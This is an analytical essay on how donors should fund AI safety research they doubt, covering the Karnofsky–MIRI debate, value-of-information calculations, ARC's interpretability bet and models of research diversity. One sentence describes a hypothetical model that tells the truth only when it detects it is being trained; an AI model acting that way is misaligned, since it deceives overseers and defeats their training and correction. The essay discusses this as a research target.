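Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed that question by email. Karnofsky said he had no idea how likely humanity was to colonise the stars or how much that would be worth, and he would not endorse either a high or a low number. He thought people in his position should give where they understood the situation. He would probably advise a week of dentistry to a dentist who knew nothing about Africa but wanted to spend a week doing the work that would most benefit it. He also thought someone without a technical background could read everything MIRI had published and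 reasonably remain unconvinced. He said donors generally needed to know MIRI's staff well, including how they had tested their own ideas, or to have sought out the best criticisms from people who understood AI, before considering it an outstanding place to give.

Yudkowsky found it wildly implausible that the charity with the best measured record of saving lives would also be the best for the distant future. He thought Karnofsky's narrower claim, about what a donor who has studied only one of these subjects should do, was much more reasonable. But he warned that doubting one's own understanding can also do harm. In 2009 he expected economists' plans for ending the recession to achieve nothing, because their models seemed so poor. By 2014 he believed that if officials had shared his despair and dropped those plans, there would have been another Great Depression. The warning applies less to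 donors, who can pass over one charity and still do good through another.

### The institute's reply and Karnofsky's change of mind

Muehlhauser agreed with many of the criticisms of the organisation and said he had been acting on them before Karnofsky published. For example, at least three staff members now checked the accounts. But he did not accept the objections to the research. He and Yudkowsky argued that a tool could also do serious damage in ways its designers had not foreseen, so developers would need safety specialists whichever kind of AI they built. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent, because agents would be more powerful. In their view, donors were funding a group of experts who could change direction as AI developed. A donor could doubt the current theory of Friendliness and still want such a group to exist, though Karnofsky's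 doubts about the staff would then matter even more.

Karnofsky eventually changed his mind about the risk. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had expected AI experts to have good reasons for their lack of concern, and had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, describes how he came to drop this belief. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject but had no concrete arguments against it. Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message was very similar to MIRI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it, but it received a great deal of favourable attention,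 and he saw no AI researcher criticise it with an argument like his about tools. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, also suggested to him that effective agents might be easier to build than effective tools.

Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the missing endorsements were much weaker evidence than he had thought. MIRI had also improved its operations. But he could accept that the problem was real without accepting MIRI's approach to it, and Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced by the research after its 2016 review. He kept his rule against betting on ideas he hadn't investigated thoroughly, but became more willing to investigate strange ones. Following the rule had been slow, since he first heard about the problem in 2007 and didn't consider the risk real until early 2015.

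### What a gift signals, and whether withholding it works

People usually take a donation as a sign that the donor thinks the work is worth funding. Outsiders need such signs because few of them can judge the research. In the exchange between Karnofsky and colleagues, Muehlhauser listed quick checks that non-experts use, such as whether accomplished academics agree with a group and whether its researchers have normal credentials. A list of donors can serve as another check, but only if the donors believed in the work. If half of them privately doubted the agenda, the list would overstate how many people its arguments had convinced. Publishing the doubts helps, but more people are likely to hear about the grant than to read the reservations.

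Donors can also use their money to press a group to explain itself or improve. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a research nonprofit may get no such warning that its work is poor. Karnofsky thought that donors who accepted his arguments would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it, "through incentive effects alone". He suggested putting the money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend grants to charities later, and announcing that it was for reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The institute would then know that money was available for its cause if it could make a better case. Supporters said that no other group was working on the problem, but a donor with such a fund could wait for one to appear.

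Muehlhauser objected that reform costs money, so withholding donations from the institute would slow reform. Yudkowsky said the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of the changes had required little more than reading standard advice and asking experienced people for help. Yudkowsky then said he had meant that he knew he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser.

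Both men may have been right. Years of donations had put little pressure on the institute to adopt cheap, well-known practices, but had kept it running long enough to hire someone who would. The episode is poor evidence that withholding money works, because the reforms began before Karnofsky's post and GiveWell had no grant to take away. MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most of its research private, which was possible partly because it was less short of money, supports the argument better.

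### How Michael Dickens chose where to give

A donor who turns down one group needs a better use for the money. Michael Dickens, a private donor who has published his reasoning since 2015, decided in 2024 that alignment research was unlikely to succeed before superintelligent AI arrived, and that working for government regulation to slow or pause AI development was more promising. He was 80% confident of the second judgement, though he said he had no expertise in AI.

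Dickens built a rough model in which a donation makes a difference only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what is needed to solve alignment. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion. Because both figures were very uncertain, an extra donation still had some chance of mattering. With his made-up inputs, policy work came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while a near-even chance of solving alignment without government action made research the better choice. He had decided to support policy before he built the model, and said he would have adjusted the model if its result had contradicted his view. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as independent support for his choice.

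He also considered Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and supports many kinds of AI safety work. In his illustration, there are ten kinds of work, each normally worth 1 unit, and a gift to Lightcone improves all ten by 20%, for a gain of 2 units. Well-directed policy work is worth 5 units, so he preferred it. Even if policy work is worth only the average 1 unit when he is wrong about it, it beats Lightcone as long as he is more than 25% likely to be right.

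He gave most of his 2024 donations to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a pause in AI development, and in 2025 he planned to give it another $40,000. He did not expect a pause to happen, but he thought every plan in the field would probably fail, and he called a pause the least bad one he knew.

MIRI was among Dickens's top candidates in both years, after it had moved from research to policy. He had long agreed with its criticisms of other people's alignment methods, and its new priorities matched his own. But in 2024 he spent only one or two hours on each organisation and passed over any if he couldn't tell what they did, though he admitted that explaining themselves takes time from their other work. Pressure from donors like him rewards groups that explain themselves well, which may not be the ones doing the best work.

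### When the research may do harm

Doubt matters more if the research might make things worse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies. On this view, even a perfectly obedient system could help a user build a weapon. Research can also do harm by giving false assurance. In Karnofsky's story about the 100 checkers, the safety argument does damage because it persuades people to switch the system on.

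Suppose that agenda B in the running example also has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100 units. Its expected value falls from 10 units to 5:

0.10 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 5

The bar is still 15 units, so the gap between B and the bar doubles from 5 units to 10. Any further benefit used to justify the gift, such as what the donor would learn from it, must now be twice as large. If the chance of the loss were 10%, the gift's expected value would be zero.

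The risk that a harmful project gets funded also grows with the number of funders. Imagine ten funders who independently consider a harmful project, each with a 15% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If the project needs only one funder, the chance that it gets funded is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

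Funding only what you believe in does not protect against the unilateralist's curse, because the funder who makes the mistake sincerely believes in the project. Before paying for research that could do harm, a donor should find out whether others have considered it and why they declined. If several well-informed funders feared the same harm, their refusals are a reason to hold back. If they only thought the work useless, or had never heard of it, the curse matters much less, because a mistake would probably just waste money.

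Donors still disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came with a seat on the company's board. Dickens argues that the grant made OpenAI richer without making it safer, though he thinks the seat was probably important in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. A defender can say that the money bought influence over a company that would have existed anyway, while a critic can answer that this influence failed when the board tried to use it, because Altman soon returned.

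Dickens reports hearing people at Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, answer the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that a company must build the most advanced models to learn how to align them. He thinks models about three-quarters as good would serve nearly as well, and that Anthropic could ask to study other companies' models. The disagreement depends on whether the most advanced models have safety problems that researchers cannot study in weaker ones. A donor with no view on that will struggle to judge whether a grant for work on the most advanced models would help or do harm.

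Even careful donors can't avoid every harm. Dickens believes that MIRI's early warnings helped motivate Altman to start OpenAI, which he considers possibly the worst thing that has ever happened. He doesn't hold this against MIRI, because he thinks nobody could have predicted it. He distrusts only groups whose work he thinks will foreseeably increase AI risk.

### Giving money and stating the doubts

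Cotton-Barratt, who gave to MIRI despite his doubts, considered withholding money an uncooperative way to change a group. He argued that a donor can give and still state concerns. MIRI's response to criticism in 2012 lends his view some support. Muehlhauser accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism on its merits, but he would have learned very little from an unexplained refusal to donate, because a group can't tell a silent critic from someone who has never heard of it.

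Open Philanthropy tried this approach on a large scale, and its grants grew while MIRI's research became harder for outsiders to assess. A group can more easily set aside criticism from a donor who funds it anyway. A donor who wants a particular change could offer a small grant and name the result that would justify a larger one. This is more cooperative than a refusal and puts more pressure on the group than an unconditional gift.

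Also, Cotton-Barratt's objection applies only to donors who withhold money as leverage. A donor who funds agenda A because it offers 15 units and B offers 10 isn't trying to influence B's researchers. That donor can tell them exactly what the doubts are and still send the whole $1M to A.

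## The case for giving in order to find out

The comparison of 15 units with 10 leaves out later decisions about agenda B. Suppose a funder will choose between A and B again in two years, with ten times as much money. A grant to B now might show where that larger sum should go, so a donor could fund B while still thinking that A is the better use of this year's money.

### What a result is worth

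The value of information is the expected value of the best decision a donor can make after learning something, minus the expected value of the best decision available now. If r is a possible result and a is a possible use of the money:

value of information = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E[value of a | r] − maxₐ E[value of a]

For each possible result, the sum takes the value of the best use of the money and weights it by how likely that result is. Leaving aside the cost of getting it, information never has negative value to someone who reasons correctly about it, but it has no value if every possible result would lead to the same choice.

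Suppose the donor gives B $1M as a trial before deciding whether to give $10M to A or B. As before, each $1M does 100 units of good if an agenda's premises are right and none if they are wrong, and the donor thinks A's premises are 15% likely to be right and B's 10%. The trial gives up 5 units of expected good, because $1M does 15 units in expectation through A and 10 through B. Without a trial, the donor gives the $10M to A, which does 150 units of expected good.

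The trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if B's premises are right and 10% of the time if they are wrong. The chance of a positive result is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%. A positive result raises the donor's credence in B from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. The $10M would then do about 471 units of good through B, 321 more than through A. A 17% chance of gaining 321 units is worth about 54.5 units. A negative result lowers the credence to about 2%, and the donor funds A as planned.

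A less accurate trial can be worth nothing:

| | Accurate trial | Inaccurate trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if B's premises are right | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of a positive result if they are wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a positive result | 17% | 51% |
| Credence in B after a positive result | 47% | 11.8% |
| Where the $10M then goes | B | A |
| Expected gain | 54.5 units | 0 |
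| Cost of the trial | 5 units | 5 units |
| Net value | 49.5 units | −5 units |

A positive result from the inaccurate trial would raise the donor's credence from 10% to nearly 12%. That is still below the 15% for agenda A, so the donor would make the same choice whatever the result.

A trial must be accurate enough to justify acting on its result. Moving the $10M to B gains 850 units if B's premises are right and loses 150 if they are wrong. If t is the chance of a positive result when B is right and f the chance when it is wrong, acting on positive results is worth 0.1 × 850 × t − 0.9 × 150 × f, or 85t − 135f. This is above zero only if a positive result is more than 135/85, or about 1.6, times as likely when B is right as when it is wrong. To cover the 5-unit cost as well, the ratio must be slightly higher. More sceptical donors need stronger evidence. If the starting credence falls from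 10% to 5%, the ratio needed before covering that cost rises from 1.6 to about 3.4.

### Thin evidence as a reason to give

The philosopher Amanda Askell argues that when two options look equally good, donors should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, although they usually prefer charities with more. *The Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2017) compares an untested coin with one that has landed heads about half the time in a million tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but the belief about the untested coin is much less resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it more. If every degree of bias in the untested coin was equally likely beforehand, five heads in a row would raise the chance of another from 50% to about 86%, while the same run from the well-tested coin would barely change the estimate.

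*Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2019) argues that a donor choosing between options of equal expected value should choose the one with less evidence. Askell's main example is a drug that costs $100 and is equally likely to add two years or ten to a patient's life. Two well-studied alternatives each add five years on average, so a doctor who goes by expected value prescribes the new drug, which has an expected benefit of six. A $5,000 trial would show whether the new drug adds two years or ten. If it adds two, the doctor switches to an older drug and each later patient gains three years. There is a 50% chance of this, so the trial is worth an expected 1.5 years per patient. Askell says the trial is worth running if there are more than 2,000 patients, but her figures seem to support a threshold of 200. The $5,000 would otherwise buy the new drug for 50 people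 and add an expected 300 years of life, which the trial would match after 200 patients.

Agenda B has a lower expected value, so the information from funding it has to be worth more than 5 units. Even if new evidence could easily change a donor's belief, somebody has to be able to produce that evidence at a reasonable price. A doctor can count how long patients live, but no $5,000 study can make a donor certain about an alignment agenda.

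Askell thinks exploring is most valuable when people can use a good answer repeatedly and when waiting for it does little harm. She expected both to be true of effective altruism because she saw it as a project lasting generations. The argument is weaker for donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years, because they have fewer later decisions to improve and more to lose by waiting. A result that comes within months may still be worth having for them.

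### How much research is enough to learn from

Daniel Dewey made a version of this argument in 2017, when he judged MIRI to be about the right size for finding out whether agent foundations mattered more than it seemed to. He wanted funders to support enough of the work to keep producing evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other AI researchers a chance to discover it and perhaps become advocates. As far as he knew, MIRI's staff did not think they needed more people to make steady progress.

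A group can be large enough to answer a question and still have uses for more money. Suppose a second $1M would raise the accurate trial's 80% to 85% and lower its 10% to 9%. By the formula above, that improvement is worth 5.6 units, barely more than the 5 units it costs. If the second $1M only paid for more of the same work, it would probably add less. The argument for giving to find out can therefore justify keeping a doubted group going without justifying its growth.

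Dewey also said his credence would be most likely to rise if he saw people try to use a complete set of axioms for reasoning to explain, predict or fix problems in real AI systems. But much of his remaining hope for agent foundations came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the systems of 2017. This test would be least informative about that scenario, and he didn't know how to get much evidence about it.

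Work on one research agenda can also provide evidence about another. Dewey said he would be more optimistic about agent foundations, MIRI's agenda, if training AI to reason from human examples turned out to have significant problems. A funder who paid for research on that kind of training was therefore already getting some evidence about MIRI's agenda.

### Hits-based giving is a different argument

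Supporters of an unlikely project sometimes cite in its defense Open Philanthropy's policy of hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. In its 2016 essay on the policy, Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It considered a $1M grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as good as one that would certainly prevent 500. Its historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. It acknowledged that looking at famous successes might give too rosy a picture. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposes a study of how often such grants succeed and offers $1,500 to whoever carries it out.

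This policy does not by itself justify funding agenda B over agenda A. B's 10 units already include its 10% chance of a hit, and A is also a long shot, with a better chance of the same payoff. A hit is also worth funding for its payoff, whether or not anybody learns from it, while a trial can be worth funding for what it teaches even if the research fails.

The two arguments can call for different grants. Open Philanthropy did not expect to justify every decision fully in writing, and it preferred to support strong leaders with few or no strings attached, which leaves researchers free to follow an unusual idea. A donor who wants to learn from a grant would rather agree with the group beforehand on what it will try and what would count as failure. Open Philanthropy's four main grants to MIRI were general support, which suits a bet on people better than a test of their agenda.

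### When a result comes too late or reaches nobody

The trial is worth 54.5 units only if whoever controls the $10M sees the result, understands it, gets it in time and acts on it. If each of these has an independent 60% chance, all four happen about 13% of the time and the trial is worth about 7 units. At 50% each, it is worth 3.4 units, which is less than it costs. The trial covers its cost only if the chance of all four happening is at least 9%.

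Selective reporting makes a published result weaker evidence. Suppose B's researchers split the money among five independent projects, each as accurate as the original trial, and publish only the best outcome. Even if B's premises are wrong, there is a 41% chance that at least one project looks like a success. The value of acting on a success falls from 54.5 units to about 30. If the group publishes nothing, the trial has no value for outsiders, though the group may learn a great deal.

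Circumstances can also change during a trial. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, planned to give £18m to a single nonprofit to develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. It then cancelled the £18m award. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than expected and that he now thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought he would probably choose no winner.

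By Dalrymple's account, ARIA changed its mind because of news from outside the programme, not because of anything the five teams had found. ARIA still benefited from proceeding in stages, because it hadn't yet committed the £18m. But a donor can get that benefit by holding money back, without paying for a trial.

### What a small donor can learn

In one of Askell's examples, a donor named Bella gives $100 to a charity to find out how much good it can do. She would probably learn little from the gift, because she could read the charity's reports without giving, and $100 is unlikely to produce any research that wouldn't have happened anyway.

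At the rates above, a donor who gives $5,000 to B's $1M trial gives up 0.025 units. If the gift makes the trial half a percentage point more likely to happen, it adds about 0.27 units of information value, far more than the donor gives up. If a large funder has already promised the full $1M, the gift doesn't make the trial any more likely, and the donor can give the $5,000 to A and read the results when everyone else does. So a small donor who gives in order to find out should first ask whether the work will go ahead without the gift.

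Small donors might learn something new where large funders don't look. A donor may know a student with an odd idea and be able to pay for three months of work, a grant too small for a foundation to investigate. The donor can follow the work closely and write down beforehand what would count as success. But if the idea works, the donor still has to convince someone with more money. Otherwise the discovery can improve only the donor's own later gifts, which may be too small to repay the cost of finding out.

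### What donors learned from MIRI's unpublished research

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was in some ways a trial. It was small, and Open Philanthropy said it would probably increase its support if a stronger argument for the research emerged. It increased its support the next year, after an outside expert praised MIRI's result on logical induction. But MIRI had presented that result to Open Philanthropy's reviewers before the first grant, so the grant had not paid for the discovery. The $500,000 may have helped MIRI write up and explain the result. But much of what changed Open Philanthropy's mind came from a review, which a funder can commission without giving the group general support.

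Donors could learn much less from the research programme MIRI began in 2017, because MIRI's policy was to keep most work private. Soares thought that even good results might have to be held back for a very long time, so donors couldn't take silence as a sign of failure. He also expected MIRI to miss out on useful criticism from outside researchers because of the policy, which made it harder for MIRI itself to discover mistakes.

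By the time MIRI announced at the end of 2020 that the project had largely failed, Open Philanthropy had already made the largest of its four general support grants. Even Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have made much the same announcement whether a good team had been working from a flawed theory or a struggling team from a sound one. Some of its researchers still had hope in the theory and were trying to rescue the work. After three years of spending, a donor had therefore learned rather little about whether to fund another team with similar ideas.

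MIRI's leaders learned more and could act on it. They shifted their own effort to searching for better plans, and some staff left. It is less clear whether the result changed what donors did. In the same update, MIRI announced a further $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, to support its research, though the fund may have decided before it knew how badly the work had gone.

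### ARC's bet in 2026

Outsiders have more information about a more recent bet, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who had tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisors about MIRI's work, returned to lead the nonprofit in 2026. ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal workings. Such an explanation might reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it detects signs that it is being trained, and developers could then train that tendency away.

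In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is feasible. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He says that achieving them would require methods that find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, work on models trained with real-world data, and answer some questions about a model's behaviour that nobody can practically answer by running it on samples. He calls this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

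ARC has also stated a conjecture that others can test. *Low probability estimation* describes it as the claim that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the underlying structure should do at least as well. ARC later wrote that this principle had generated many concrete technical problems. It has announced a public contest on one of them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants get the weights of a neural network and must predict its average internal activity more accurately than they could by running it on a comparable number of inputs. AIcrowd, the contest's co-organiser, reports that ARC's own methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

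Progress in the contest would be public and easy to judge, but it might be weak evidence about the larger goal, because the contest uses networks with random weights and trained ones are much harder to analyse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entrants make good progress 90% of the time if ARC's larger agenda is sound and 60% of the time if it is not. Good progress is then only 1.5 times as likely if the agenda is sound, so a donor who starts out 10% confident that it is sound ends at about 14% and still prefers agenda A.

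The possibility of early failure could be worth more. Suppose a sound agenda always survives its first year, while half of unsound ones visibly fail. If ARC's agenda survives, the donor's credence rises from 10% to 18%, which is enough to move the $10M. A $1M trial with these odds is worth 17.5 units. It would cover its 5-unit cost if at least 41% of unsound agendas failed visibly within the year. If a sound agenda also had a 20% chance of looking like a failure, the minimum would rise to 53%. Christiano's "significant" chance could be above or below these figures, so a donor should ask him for a number and what results would make ARC give up.

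The donor should also ask whether ARC needs the money. In his post, Christiano appeals for staff but doesn't ask for donations. If ARC can already pay for the next year's work, the donor will learn just as much from that work even if they give the money to someone else.

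## The case for keeping several research approaches alive

How much money a group already has matters even to a donor who expects to learn nothing from the gift. So far, each $1M in the running example has had the same value, regardless of how much the agenda had already received. In practice, the first researchers on a problem tend to take the most promising questions, so later money usually achieves less.

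Suppose the marginal value of each agenda falls as e^(−x/10), where x is the number of millions already spent. The first money is worth 15 units per $1M in agenda A and 10 in agenda B, as before. If A has had $15M and B only $2M, the next $1M is worth:

A: 15 × e^(−1.5) ≈ 3.35 units

B: 10 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 8.19 units

A donor who thinks A is more likely to be right should therefore fund B. (The figures ignore that each dollar of the $1M adds slightly less value than the one before.) The two agendas become equally good uses of money when A's funding lead shrinks to about $4.1M, so the donor should keep funding B until B has received almost $11M.

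The result depends on how fast returns fall, which nobody has measured. If the 10 in the exponent were 50, the next $1M would be worth 11.1 units in A and 9.6 in B, and A is better at any figure above about 32. With the 10 unchanged, A would also be better if the donor's credence in B were below about 4% rather than 10%. So diminishing returns can justify funding an agenda the donor doubts, but not one the donor thinks is nearly hopeless.

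### When B adds less than it seems to

The calculation adds the agendas' successes together, so it counts solving alignment twice as worth twice as much as solving it once. If one success is enough, money for agenda B is wasted whenever agenda A works.

Suppose returns fall because, as spending grows, an agenda with correct premises is more likely to have succeeded already. If their premises are right, A has a 78% chance of success after $15M and B has an 18% chance after $2M. If the two sets of premises are independent, the next $1M is worth 7.23 units in B and 3.29 in A. The possibility that A succeeds lowers B's value by about an eighth, which is too little to change the decision, because A will probably fail.

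The decision can change if the agendas' premises tend to be right or wrong together. Two approaches that look different may both assume that developers will have years to apply the results, or that future AI systems will resemble present ones. In the extreme case, B's premises can be right only if A's are too. The next $1M is then worth 1.83 units in B and 2.94 in A, so A is again the better choice. With these numbers, B loses its advantage if A's premises are right in at least 81% of the cases in which B's are. A donor who wants variety should therefore compare the agendas' assumptions as well as their research.

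B may also need a minimum amount of money before it achieves anything. Suppose its returns start only after the first $5M and then fall as before. A $1M gift would take B from $2M to $3M and achieve nothing unless other donors made up the rest. A $6M gift would cover the missing $3M and do about 26 units of good with the remainder, against 15 units if the whole sum went to A. Giving everything to B does more good than giving everything to A once the gift exceeds about $4.2M. A large funder can therefore start a neglected agenda that a small donor could not start alone.

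### Kitcher's chemists

Philosophers of science have worked out much of this argument for how to allocate researchers rather than money. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had built models.

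In his model, a method's chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here n is the number of people using it, p is its chance with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. He assumes a fixed workforce of N. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of workers for the more promising method is then:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

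The community should divide its workers between the two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Division makes sense if there are many workers, if adding workers quickly improves a method's chances, or if the methods are almost equally promising. The example of A and B has the same form. A planner who could redistribute the whole $17M would give about $10.5M to A and $6.5M to B.

Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly until enough people work on them. A chemist who leaves the popular method for one of these achieves almost nothing alone, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move the whole staff at once. A large grant could do the same for an AI safety agenda by funding enough researchers together.

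Choosing between theories works differently, because a community that backs a false theory may waste all its effort. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Everyone working on the true one gains u₁, everyone working on the false one loses u₁, and a divided community that settles the question gains a smaller amount, u₂. If a true theory has a chance p of overcoming its current difficulties when enough scientists pursue it, the community should divide when:

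p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the theories have probabilities of 51% and 49%, and u₂ is half of u₁, division is better as long as p exceeds 4%. At 60% and 40%, p must exceed 40%. AI safety agendas fit this model less well, since all of them could be wrong.

Scientists don't have to be altruistic to divide work among methods. Kitcher shows that people who only want a prize will leave a crowded method because too many others share its chance of winning. If a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join, they settle roughly in proportion to the methods' promise. For example, if two methods have chances of 15% and 10%, about 60% of people would choose the better one. Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others came. In his view, rewards help distribute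 resources among research programmes for society's benefit, and rewarding only the winner suits cases where a second success adds little.

*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings will replicate, while the rule discourages people from checking. The objection matters in AI safety because a false assurance could be dangerous, so it may be well worth paying a team to repeat another's work.

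Kitcher also assumes that scientists know each method's chances of success. He defended this as an idealisation of the ordinary sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg examined such idealisations in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010). Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative that is closer to a donor's position, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches without knowing beforehand which ones will succeed. Kitcher's formula shows which facts matter, but a donor who doesn't know p or k can't use it to split a budget.

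### How long disagreement should last

Kitcher's formulas describe how a community divides its work at one moment. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, looks at what happens as evidence comes in. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with an example about doctors. The doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether it is better or worse. In each round, every doctor tries the drug that seems better 1,000 times, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If unlucky results with the new drug lead everyone to go back to the old one, nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake, because trials of the old drug provide no information about the new one.

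Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner than less connected groups but were wrong more often, because one unlucky run could mislead the whole group. Doctors with extreme initial beliefs also helped, because they kept testing a drug that others had given up on. But when Zollman combined limited communication with extreme beliefs, the doctors never agreed on the better drug. He concluded that diversity is valuable only if it is temporary. MIRI came close to this combination after 2018, when its researchers held strong and unusual views and kept most of their results private, though they eventually gave up their main project.

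Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. Limiting communication helped only when learning was difficult because there were few researchers, samples were small and the options were almost equally good. In groups of ten, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. In groups of 100, with the original 50.1%, fully connected researchers found the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Researchers connected in a ring were right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

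In every model they discussed, a community needed some temporary diversity. They thought it could achieve this better by having researchers keep testing an option that looks worse, rather than by restricting what people tell each other. In a related model, communication improved results once researchers were willing to explore in this way. A donor who funds B while preferring A is doing something similar, and the field gains most if B's researchers publish what they find.

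AI safety shares some features with the difficult cases, including few researchers and little decisive evidence. But nobody knows whether its research agendas are almost equally good. The models also assume that work on a doubtful option produces honest evidence about it, which donors can't take for granted.

Zollman's historical example has become less convincing too. Medical researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and it returned only in the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause. In the usual account, researchers dropped the idea because of a 1954 study in which Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and, using an unsuitable method, found no bacteria. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade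 before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea. They did give up on a correct theory too early, but probably not because Palmer's mistake spread too fast.

Diversity can lead researchers to the right answer, but according to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), the mechanisms that create it can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In AI safety, that delay would be very harmful if researchers found a good method shortly before developers needed it.

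### Salamon's case against competing for approval

These models don't show who should decide which doubted ideas survive. In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Anna Salamon argued that in AI safety this should mostly be up to the researchers. She was on MIRI's board and had worked there from 2008 to 2012, but was speaking for herself.

In Salamon's account, an idea begins as a glimmer that one researcher can't put into words, then becomes an intuition they can share with a few officemates. Later, many people in the field read about it and find it interesting but disagree about its value. In the last stage, it becomes clear work whose value everyone in the field recognises. Many ideas turn out to be mirages along the way. Like the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Salamon thought that no work reaches the last stage in a field that lacks an agreed framework.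 She thought AI safety was still such a field, so even good research might take years to become clear to outsiders.

Salamon therefore wanted researchers to have secure funding that didn't depend on a particular institution, and to be free to move to whichever approach attracted them. Agendas would compete for researchers rather than for funders' approval. She argued that someone working on a problem usually has a more detailed sense of where it may lead than a funder. People who worry about their next grant will choose work that evaluators are likely to find useful, and those evaluations are unreliable in a field like this. She accepted that security might make the typical researcher less productive, but she expected it to improve the best work, where she thought most of the value lies. She also wanted people trained in different subjects, such as physics, mathematics and AI, so that they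 wouldn't all think alike.

Cotton-Barratt generally agreed, but not with Salamon's remark that pressure to be clear was unlikely to help. In his experience, researchers who try to explain an idea often discover that they don't understand it, and this improves the research. Salamon answered that explaining work already under way is good, but that choosing work because it will be easy to explain can keep people from attempting ambitious problems. Cotton-Barratt accepted the distinction but still suspected that MIRI put too little effort, or the wrong kind of effort, into explaining its foundations. He wanted its researchers to keep a formal theory separate from their reasons for studying it, and to say so if the real reason was a "slightly incoherent intuition".

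A funder will find it hard to reward clear explanation without also rewarding safe choices. Salamon pointed out that funders can most easily observe whether the research makes sense to the reader. A funder could choose the researchers first, let them pick their problems, and ask for a clear account only afterwards.

Even then, someone must decide which researchers get secure funding, and a funder who doubts an agenda may also doubt the people drawn to it. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) contrasts competition through research proposals with block funding, which universities can receive without competing for it. An independent nonprofit has no comparable income unless donors provide it. MIRI came close to having it after 2017, and its new research largely failed. This is only weak evidence against Salamon, who expected better successes to come with more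 unproductive work. We can't tell from one group whether the successes come often enough to justify funding the rest.

### Several agendas or several organisations

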